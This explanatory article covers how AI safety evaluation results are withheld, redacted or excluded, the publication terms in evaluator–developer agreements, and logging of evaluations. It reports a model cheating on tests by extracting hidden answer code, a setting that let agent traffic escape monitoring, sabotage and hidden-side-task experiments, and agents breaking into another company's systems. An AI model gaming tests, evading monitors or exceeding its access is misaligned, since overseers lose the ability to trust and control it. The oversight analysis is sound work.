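# Recording and disclosing withheld, redacted and excluded results in AI safety evaluations

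## What is left out of AI safety evaluations, and why

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test or investigation of an AI model, or of the safeguards around it, that aims to show how dangerous or safe the model is. A typical evaluation might test whether the model can break into a computer network or help somebody make a weapon. The company that builds the model (the developer) runs many of these tests itself, and may also let in outside evaluators, including government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits like METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Public reports on these tests rarely contain everything the testers found. Developers and evaluators have good reasons for some of the omissions, but readers may be unable to tell from a report whether a particular omission was justified.

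### How a test becomes a public document

A developer tests a model before release and keeps the results in its own files. Outside evaluators tend to start late. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has and rarely have more than a few weeks. Typically, the evaluator gives the developer a private report, the developer checks it for errors and confidential material, and some version then becomes public.

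Most results from outside evaluators reach the public through a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Developers also publish risk reports, which present arguments and evidence about how much risk their models pose. Some evaluators publish their own accounts.

For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version without the usual safety restrictions, along with the raw text the model writes while working through a problem and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations, twelve of them in partnership with a developer. The other three, all on DeepSeek or Qwen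 models, had no company involvement. An evaluator working without the developer receives no inside information, so it has none to keep confidential or report.

### What can be missing

A withheld result exists but does not appear in the published report. Examples come to light mostly when an auditor, someone who checks another party's evaluation, record or report, has seen more than the public has. METR audited Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. Part of the report's case rested on an automated scan that checked whether the model's training environments rewarded seeking power. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said in private correspondence that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that people had done a basic check of those. Anthropic also said that its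 experiments on whether the model could slip a hidden side task past a monitor had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported.

Neither fact was in Anthropic's report, but METR published both. The flaw in the side-task experiments had made the model look more dangerous than it was, so developers do not only leave out information that hurts them. After learning of the flaw, METR was slightly less worried about the ability the experiments tested and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. Anthropic also told METR why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. This explanation persuaded METR to drop an objection, but it remains private.

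A redaction is the removal of specific text, figures or evidence from a report before its release. The same Anthropic report had five, each explained in a footnote. Four were for "intellectual property protection" and the fifth was for "public safety reasons". METR read all five passages unredacted and judged that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought some of the information in one passage could have been released with little downside.

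An excluded result is a run or score that someone leaves out of the analysis, for example because the model cheated or the task was broken. A great deal can hang on this, as the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR tries to estimate a model's time horizon: how long a task can be, counted in the time a skilled person would need for it, before the model fails half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated a lot. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR therefore worked out the time horizon in three ways:

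| Treatment of the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR published all three estimates and considered none of them a robust measurement. If it had published only one, without mentioning cheating, outside readers could not have known that a different rule for counting the same runs would multiply the estimate by six or more.

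An unmarked omission is something left out of a report with no sign that it is missing, so clear examples are hard to find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper on evaluation by outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to that of employees, describes a partial example. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew on nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR noted in the report that some supporting context had been removed, but did not mark each place, so readers cannot tell where the gaps are.

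Some results are missing because nobody ran the test. A reader who finds no score cannot tell whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and withheld the result. For example, METR complained that Anthropic's evidence on how well Claude Opus 4.6 can disguise its reasoning was limited and did not use strong methods such as fine-tuning (extra training that can bring out an ability a model does not normally show). METR could ask Anthropic about such things, and asked it more than two dozen questions. Someone with only a public report cannot do that, and asking the evaluator may not help either. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because listeners can work out by elimination what it does have access to.

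### Who may see what

A result the public never sees may be known to dozens of people, and may also be unknown to most of the evaluator's own staff. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating that model can generate or read its outputs.

Charnock and colleagues note that findings may go to everyone at the developer or only to a few designated people. They recommend that a named senior employee responsible for safety always receive them, and that serious or unresolved concerns go on to the board or a comparable body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A government body would receive a largely unredacted account, but only of grave cases that the company had failed to deal with. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose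 giving the full report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. When METR ran its first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, its public report described no formal procedure for taking a finding higher if Anthropic had declined to act. Statutes now impose some duties to inform regulators, separate from any agreement between evaluator and developer.

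Which version of a report someone reads can matter a good deal. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had public and private versions, and METR saw both, along with other internal data. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" in Anthropic's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

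### The reasons for holding results back

Few people dispute that some details are too dangerous to publish. Developers already withhold the specifics of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which describe how someone might use an AI system to cause harm with these weapons. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to publish less about their safeguards too, as criminals and states look for ways around them.

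Security is a similar reason to withhold results, though often a temporary one. Charnock and colleagues recount that, during the assessment at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single software setting relabeled an AI agent's traffic so that the monitoring system skipped it. Publishing this before the fix would have shown others how to evade the monitor. Publishing is much less risky after the fix, so a security reason for delay does not automatically justify withholding the result permanently.

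Trade secrets account for a large share of redactions, and evaluators are sympathetic to the concern. METR calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental leaks of intellectual property, and sees value in developers being able to share technical details in confidence. The developers' strongest argument is that companies would show evaluators less if they expected everything to be published, and the evaluators' conclusions would be worse as a result.

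A newer reason for withholding evidence is that it could help rivals move faster. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and also risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the risks worse.

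This argument has some merit, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing methods for achieving it adds to the danger. But a company with competitors would want to withhold those methods anyway, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to the decision. In the meantime, the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal, as Infobae noted.

Other reasons for withholding material are more routine. Legal privilege keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that shares board minutes and incident reports with outsiders could later be compelled to disclose them. Internal records also contain personal data and other companies' confidential information. If a government tester draws on classified material, neither the developer nor the evaluator is free to release it. Evaluators also keep their test questions secret,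 because a later model may train on questions that circulate, and its score would then partly measure memory. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data.

People on both sides reject withholding a finding because it is unfavorable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a developer hosting embedded evaluators could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings simply because they look bad. Charnock and colleagues agree. This rule is hard to apply because an embarrassing result is nearly always commercially sensitive too, and such labels can be applied too broadly. METR found that one of the four passages Anthropic had redacted as intellectual property in the Opus 4.6 report contained no intellectual property,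 although it was commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues also expect pressure to leave a near miss out of a summary because it caused no harm.

Developers do publish some bad news. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on Anthropic's own account of the lapse, in which the company admitted that before April 2026 a malicious actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that the respectable reasons explain most of what is missing from public documents. This is their judgment rather than a count, which outsiders probably could not make.

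### From the first pilots to current reporting

The public had no claim to the results of METR's earliest work with developers. When METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, it tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. It reported on the work in March 2023, and some people described the testing as an audit. METR later asked them to stop. It called the exercises informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements, in which it had no "right or responsibility to disclose our findings to anyone outside the labs". Nobody had formally expected the findings to inform the release decision, and METR had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 did disclose gaps in the testing. It said that the evaluators could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, and that a reliable judgment would require both.

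METR now publishes regularly under its own name, on terms that vary between engagements. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information.

Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on outside assessments across the industry as "sparse and inconsistent". Many of them work for organizations that carry out or promote such assessments, including METR, and they relied on their own experience where they found no published literature. They therefore have a stake in the answer, but they also have access to contracts and drafts that few others see. They found that the format and substance of reporting vary between developers and within the same developer. System cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and leave out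 how they tested. By some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined over time. They write that a reader can rarely establish from public information alone the exact conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. Some developers do not usually say who did the testing. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors, and it is typically unclear whether those assessors may talk about their work.

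## Agreeing in advance what may be published

An evaluator's freedom to talk about its work depends mostly on an agreement it signs before it has seen anything. If the terms are still open when there is a finding to argue about, the evaluator has little to bargain with, because the developer controls the model and the data and often has a right to refuse. Charnock and colleagues note that companies already agree on the rules in advance with the people they hire to test their computer security.

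### Confidentiality and approval

An engagement usually starts with a nondisclosure agreement, which bars the evaluator from sharing what it learns in confidence. Reuters saw a contract between an AI company and an evaluator that barred the evaluator from putting confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. Technology companies ask the same of most firms they work with, but for an evaluator it means that anything it wants to publish about the company's internal workings needs an exception.

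The secrecy may also cover where the evaluator stores its own notes, whether they can leave the building, and when it must delete them. Charnock and colleagues accept some of these restrictions, because a ban on taking copies away can make a developer more willing to show things on site. But they warn that too much developer control over the notes undermines the evaluator's independence. They also suggest that the agreement preserve staff's legal rights as whistleblowers, and that the developer promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope.

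A developer that has the right to approve a draft report, and not just to comment on it and correct mistakes, can stop its publication. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers would look for confidential material and not judge conclusions about safety. METR could also freely publish anything that depended only on information that was public by then. OpenAI could legally block the rest for reasons outside the understanding, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

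Outsiders cannot tell whether an informal understanding would hold unless an evaluator finds something the developer badly wants to keep quiet. The developer could then invoke the contract instead.

METR had already obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its nonpublic information METR could use in the public report, but no company had a right to approve the report itself. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication, and it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments.

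METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. That seems right, though the companies kept a good deal of power. Even if a company cannot change the conclusions, choosing which facts appear beside them gives it some influence over how convincing they look.

### What the developer may cut, and for how long

The broadest redaction right covers anything that is not already public. All four companies had this right over the Frontier Risk Report, and could also ask METR to anonymize information about them. OpenAI had nearly the same right over a report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except an agreed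 description of the engagement's scope and terms.

Anthropic could likewise remove any nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A broad redaction right therefore need not prevent an evaluator from publishing its conclusions, but it can leave readers with little basis for accepting them except trust in the evaluator.

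A narrower right to redact applies only for listed reasons. Two such lists appeared within a week of each other in September 2026. The first, Dario Amodei's, includes commercially sensitive and legally privileged material. The second came in a public letter to AI companies from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would permit redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

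Amodei's list covers "commercially sensitive" material, a much broader category than the "intellectual property" on the signatories' list. For example, METR judged a passage in the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report commercially sensitive but not intellectual property. Amodei's list would allow that passage to be cut, but the signatories' list would not, unless the passage touched some other protected interest. The signatories' list also leaves out legal privilege, which no developer is likely to give up.

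Somebody also has to decide whether a passage belongs in a listed category. When the developer decides, as is common, the list limits what it can remove only to the extent that somebody else can see what was removed and object.

If its review has no deadline, a developer can bury a finding about an AI model by taking months over the draft, since the finding may be stale by then. The letter's signatories want a "time-limited redaction process" but give no number of days. A separate expiry date for each redaction would limit how long the material stays withheld. This would suit security redactions best, since many can be lifted once the vulnerability is fixed. Trade secrets last longer, though many probably do not last very long in such a fast-moving field.

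### Leaving early

METR gave each company in the Frontier Risk Report a silent exit, which is the right to leave the evaluation without the public being told. A company could leave for any reason until it approved the use of its nonpublic information. METR says it offered this because its work depends on good relationships with companies. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether another company started and withdrew.

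Charnock and colleagues describe a milder version, an exit clause under which the developer may block publication of the findings but the public still learns that the engagement took place, what it was for and when it happened. They think this could persuade hesitant developers to take part, but acknowledge that a developer could keep every adverse finding from the public. Elsewhere they argue for guarantees that developers cannot block findings, so the exit clause is best read as an initial concession to encourage participation.

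The milder clause is much better than letting a developer block a report secretly. The developer has to accept that people will know it blocked one, and journalists and regulators will then know what to ask about.

### The right to say that something is missing

An evaluator that cannot stop a redaction may still be able to tell readers about it. The weakest useful right is to say that redactions took place. A stronger right is to publish a redaction statement, in which the evaluator reports whether anything was removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR had both rights in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. An even stronger right lets the evaluator dispute a redaction in public.

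These rights give a developer a reason to redact only material it really cares about, because the evaluator can complain publicly about excessive cuts that readers might otherwise not notice. The complaint will always be somewhat vague, though, because the evaluator cannot show readers the disputed passage. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

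The right is also useful only if the evaluator is willing to exercise it. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a redaction explicitly only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says it had "a relatively high bar" for which redactions it resisted.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

For a few weeks in September 2026, the developers and the evaluators seemed to agree. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei committed Anthropic to provide this access whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would also be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on access, and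 OpenAI said within days that assessors should have "editorial independence".

The evaluators' letter followed on September 18. Besides the limits on redaction, the signatories asked for:

- evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, and whose pay does not depend on what they find
- several evaluation organizations at each company, free to say where they disagree
- narrower nondisclosure agreements, and prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board
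- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report
- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by mid-October, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter is partly a trade association's list of demands, and some of its signatories also wrote the literature that recommends the same things. They include Miles Brundage and two of Charnock's coauthors, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper.

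The signatories cited one written example of such conditions, the standard *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), and METR staff helped to write it. The letter cites the Frontier Risk Report as an example of early adoption. Adopting the standard evidently did not stop METR from offering companies a silent exit.

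In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, and the companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The one-page document contained nothing on how the reviews should work or who could publish what, so those questions went back to private negotiation.

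Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. They said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on October 5, though by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One source said the parties had discussed having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

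Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic said that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

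These replies do not refute much of the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI denied wanting approval of the *full* text, but it could still have wanted a very broad right to remove parts of it. However, the sources were anonymous and were describing talks in progress, and the terms Anthropic announced days later were better for evaluators than the ones in the story.

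Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) said that evaluators would see safety information the company could not make public, and would publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Reuters described three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge publicly. Those in the third have publication rights similar to the second tier's, and their access is close to an employee's.

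SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the first tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. METR went straight into the third tier with six staff, who got desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models stayed off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worried that model designs could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but said it would generally try to share the designs, after internal approval, when the stakes justified it. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides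 agreed on beforehand.

OpenAI signed its own agreements on November 16, with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, include an unusual rule about conversations. Apollo may not publish information based on what OpenAI employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule presumably keeps an engineer's offhand remark from being published as fact about the company. But such a remark may be the only evidence of a weakness that nobody wrote down. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Those interviews would be of limited use to readers if the company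 then had to vouch for the answers.

The agreements compare as follows:

| Agreement | Can the developer stop publication? | What the developer may remove | What the evaluator may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol report (OpenAI and METR) | Yes, for anything that depends on nonpublic information | Any nonpublic information | METR disclosed OpenAI's review and its legal powers |
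| Frontier Risk Report (four companies and METR) | No, but each company could leave silently before approving use of its information | Any nonpublic information about itself | METR noted removals that it judged highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation (OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research) | Not the description of scope and terms | Any other nonpublic information | How much the redactions mattered |
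| Assessment of AI research speed (Anthropic and METR, October 2026) | METR published its main conclusions freely | Any nonpublic information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Yes | Anthropic approves the whole report | Reuters mentions no such right |
| Anthropic's second tier | No | Passages that Anthropic requires the evaluator to redact | The evaluator may challenge redactions publicly |
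| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | No | Narrow categories fixed in advance | METR may challenge redactions publicly without revealing their contents |
| OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research | Not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Confidential information, including evidence; staff conversations without attestation | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

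Two of the rows seem to conflict. Anthropic announced narrow redaction categories for METR in October, but three weeks later METR published an assessment from which Anthropic had been entitled to remove any nonpublic information. The assessment may have been done under a separate or older agreement. If not, the categories were broader in practice than they sounded. Either way, each report needs to state the terms that applied to it, even if the developer has described its terms in general.

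### How much the public is told

Agreements also differ in what kind of publication they promise. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, distinguish four levels of disclosure.

At the lowest level of disclosure, the public learns nothing, not even that a review took place. The developer still receives the findings and may act on them. It runs no risk of embarrassment or leaks, which makes it easier to agree to the review, but nobody outside can press it to fix anything.

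The next level of disclosure is a statement that says only that a review happened, with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates. This is slightly risky because people may assume the developer passed, when the statement would read the same if the evaluator had found serious problems.

A summary report gives the scope, the main findings, the evaluator's access, the limitations and the recommendations, but not the detailed evidence. Checking it for secrets takes less time, and the developer can publish a reply that commits it to particular fixes. However, readers cannot check the reasoning, and the evaluator and developer may argue over which findings are important enough to include.

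A detailed report adds methods, evidence and open questions, so that readers can separate well-supported conclusions from tentative ones. It takes more work to review and gives a developer more to worry about. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level of detail at least every quarter. They would give the evaluator editorial control and limit the developer to narrowly defined redactions. The evaluator would explain whether any redaction affected its conclusions, and the developer would publish how it plans to respond to the recommendations, with its reasons for rejecting any important ones.

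The redaction terms can undo the choice of disclosure level. METR's October assessment of Anthropic was a detailed report, but redactions removed most of the best evidence, so readers could check its central argument roughly as well as if they had only a summary. An evaluator offered a "full public report" should therefore review the redaction categories before agreeing to it.

### What loose terms buy

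The case for terms that favor developers is that participation has so far been mostly voluntary. A company that fears a hostile report can refuse to take part, and then the public gets neither the report nor the fixes that a private review might have prompted. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR obtained the companies' most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and a wide range of information about how the companies used and monitored AI. Some of the four companies might have refused without the option to withdraw silently, but nobody outside the negotiations knows.

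But an evaluator can have both more access and more freedom to publish. METR says that the same project gave it more direct access to nonpublic information and more editorial independence than earlier engagements. Similarly, under Anthropic's tiers, the most trusted evaluator sees the most and needs no approval to publish. Trust seems to make both possible, and a developer can get some of that trust by controlling leaks at the source. For example, METR's embedded team keeps its work even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The better such precautions work, the less reason a developer has to control the text as well.

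A system based on trust is problematic when the developer decides who has earned that trust. An evaluator in Anthropic's first tier needs the company's approval for its report while hoping for promotion to a tier where it would not. Even if everyone behaves well, this makes it awkward to report bad results. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and, "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

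Evaluators themselves have given some evidence of this. METR wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research said that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They deserve credit for reporting this. Their account also shows that even evaluators with a strong contract and a good reputation face this pressure, which is presumably worse for those with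 neither.

Evaluators can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies and needs them to invite it back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 does not solve this problem, because a company can use future access to influence a current evaluation. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard's employment checks miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Better drafting could probably fix those gaps, but probably not the problem of future access, because no agreement for one evaluation can oblige a developer to commission another.

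Gyges goes further and argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. A major difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. But Gyges's point is a stronger argument against substituting evaluators for regulation than against having them, because an evaluator that a company can dismiss is still useful if the dismissal is public.

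Terms that favor the developer seem defensible for a pilot, when the alternative is no access and everyone is still learning what goes wrong. They are much harder to defend once a developer cites the evaluation as evidence that its models are safe, because a favorable report means less if the developer could have suppressed an unfavorable one. Removing a training method or the details of a security hole usually does readers little harm, and the developer has good reason to protect such information. Readers lose much more when a report omits a conclusion, or when the evaluation itself is kept secret, and these omissions mainly protect the developer's reputation. An evaluator with little bargaining power should give way on details first and hold out for the right to publish its conclusions and disclose that the evaluation took place.

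### A model clause

A developer and an evaluator who want to protect real secrets without suppressing unfavorable results could sign an agreement like the one below. The time periods are illustrative.

| Wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The evaluator decides what its report concludes. The developer may comment on a draft but has no right to approve it. | A developer vetoing a conclusion because it rests on nonpublic information |
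| The developer may remove only trade secrets, legally privileged material, personal or third-party confidential information, and details that would endanger security or public safety. It may not remove a finding because the finding is unfavorable. | Use of a label like "commercially sensitive" to hide embarrassment |
| The developer has 14 days to request redactions and must give a reason for each. After that the evaluator may publish. | A review that drags on until the finding is out of date |
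| A security redaction ends when the developer has fixed the weakness, unless publication would still endanger others. The parties reconsider every other redaction after a year. | Permanent secrecy for a temporary reason |
| The evaluator may always tell readers that the developer removed material, whether the conclusions depend on it, and whether the evaluator objects, without revealing the contents. | Invisible redactions, and redactions that cost the developer nothing |
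| Either party may end the work early. The evaluator may then publish the names of the parties, the purpose, the dates and who ended it. | A silent exit |
| The developer will not sue the evaluator, or cut short its agreed access or funding, because of a finding it reached within the agreed scope. Nothing here limits anyone's legal right to report a danger to the authorities. | Punishment for bad news during the engagement, and the use of a confidentiality agreement to silence whistleblowers |

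## Logging every test, including those excluded from the score

An evaluator can report that it omitted a result only if it knows the result existed. Keeping track of results gets harder as the number of tests grows. One time horizon estimate takes about 1,000 runs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR often has to restart some of them because its infrastructure fails or a task needs fixing. Months later, the team may not remember which runs it dropped or why.

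An evaluation log records every evaluation planned or run and what happened to each result. With a good log, an auditor can distinguish a withheld result from a test that crashed or never ran.

### What to record, and when

A test's first log entry should come before the test runs. People who write the log afterwards can leave out a test with an awkward result. They can also choose whichever way of counting the runs gives the score they hoped for, perhaps without noticing.

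Researchers in other fields deal with this through preregistration, which means committing to a plan before collecting data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends it for AI too. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a demanding version, in which the team reviews and approves the experiments and a draft report of the results before setting up the model. A log can be simpler, recording only the question, the tasks, the planned number of attempts, the score that would cause concern and the rule for excluding runs.

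An entry for an invented hacking test might look like this once the work is finished:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered | March 2. Evaluation 17: can the model break into a small company's network? |
| Plan | 100 attempts. A pass rate of 50% or more triggers further testing. Cheating counts as failure. |
| Model version | Release candidate 3, with safeguards switched off |
| Dates of the run | March 9 to 11 |
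| Settings | High reasoning effort, up to 10 million tokens (units of text) per attempt, fourth version of the prompt, exact version of the test code |
| Attempts | 100 completed. Three others crashed, and the team restarted them. |
| Result | 60 passes before exclusions, 45 after |
| Exclusions and reason | 15 passes in which the model read the answer from a hidden file |
| Who decided, and when | Two named reviewers, March 13, under the registered rule. Both had already seen the score. |
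| Publication | Score published, task details redacted for security. Head of security decided on April 2. The evaluator holds the original. |

An evaluator who finds a broken task halfway through should fix it and add a dated amendment to the log, leaving the original entry in place. METR similarly keeps a public list of updates to its time horizon page, including one from March 2026 that corrected a statistical mistake affecting its measurements.

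The log should record each test's settings, which can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance at hacking simulated networks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget. A low score recorded without its budget could therefore reflect either a weak model or too few tokens. NAAIMES adds that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it, so the log should also name the host.

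Evaluators usually try many prompts and settings before the final test, because a badly chosen prompt can hide what a model can do. NAAIMES recommends recording which settings the team tried and discarded, and labeling each run as debugging, development or final. It also recommends tuning on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. If a team uses the same questions for both, the settings it picks will have scored well partly by chance. NAAIMES suggests starting with a split of 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

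The evaluator needs to keep the full transcripts as well as the log entry, which only points to them. They should show what the model received, what it wrote, what it did to its test environment and how any automatic grader scored it. Without these records, nobody can later check whether an exclusion was fair. NAAIMES recommends keeping all of this. But because its list is designed to make results reproducible, it has no field for whether a result was later published or withheld, and an evaluator has to add one.

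### Who keeps the log

The developer can keep the most complete log, though it also has the most to gain from a missing entry. It runs many tests on early versions of a model that no outsider sees, and its software can create an entry automatically whenever a test starts.

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to leave out a bad result, and it can vouch for the tests it ran itself. But it may know nothing about the developer's internal tests, and its contract may require it to delete its notes when the work ends.

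A third party, such as a government institute, can hold a copy of the log that neither of the other parties can secretly change. But it knows only what they send it, and each extra copy of sensitive material increases the risk of theft. The developer could avoid sending sensitive material by depositing only the registrations, or a cryptographic hash of the log, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone later altered an entry, the log would no longer match the deposited hash.

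The best arrangement is probably for the developer and the evaluator to keep separate logs and send their registrations to a third party before testing starts. If a joint test then appears in only one log, somebody can ask why. How long each must keep its records depends partly on the law.

Whoever holds the log also has to control who reads it. METR, for example, uses six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within METR. It starts the name of each document and chat channel with the level, so staff don't have to remember it. Nobody can share a document externally unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing. Each evaluation of an unreleased model gets its own secret copy of the code. METR also keeps and reviews a separate log of slips and near misses.

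An evaluation log can span several of these levels. METR applies its tightest restrictions to an unreleased model's capabilities, the developer's identity and the evaluation timeline, so a complete entry for such a model would have to stay with the few people working on it. METR already shares its methods more widely among its staff, so more of them could see the task descriptions. Much of the rest could be shared with them once the model is public.

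Restricting access this tightly leaves fewer people who could notice that an entry has disappeared. At least one senior person outside the project should therefore be able to see every entry, even if they cannot open the transcripts.

### A ledger that adds up

Even if most of the log has to stay secret, the developer can usually publish the totals. Suppose that a developer registers 40 evaluations of a new model:

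| What happened | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Planned | 40 |
| Not run | 4 |
| Run | 36 |
| Run but invalid | 2 |
| Valid results | 34 |
| Published in full | 27 |
| Published with redactions | 4 |
| Withheld | 3 |

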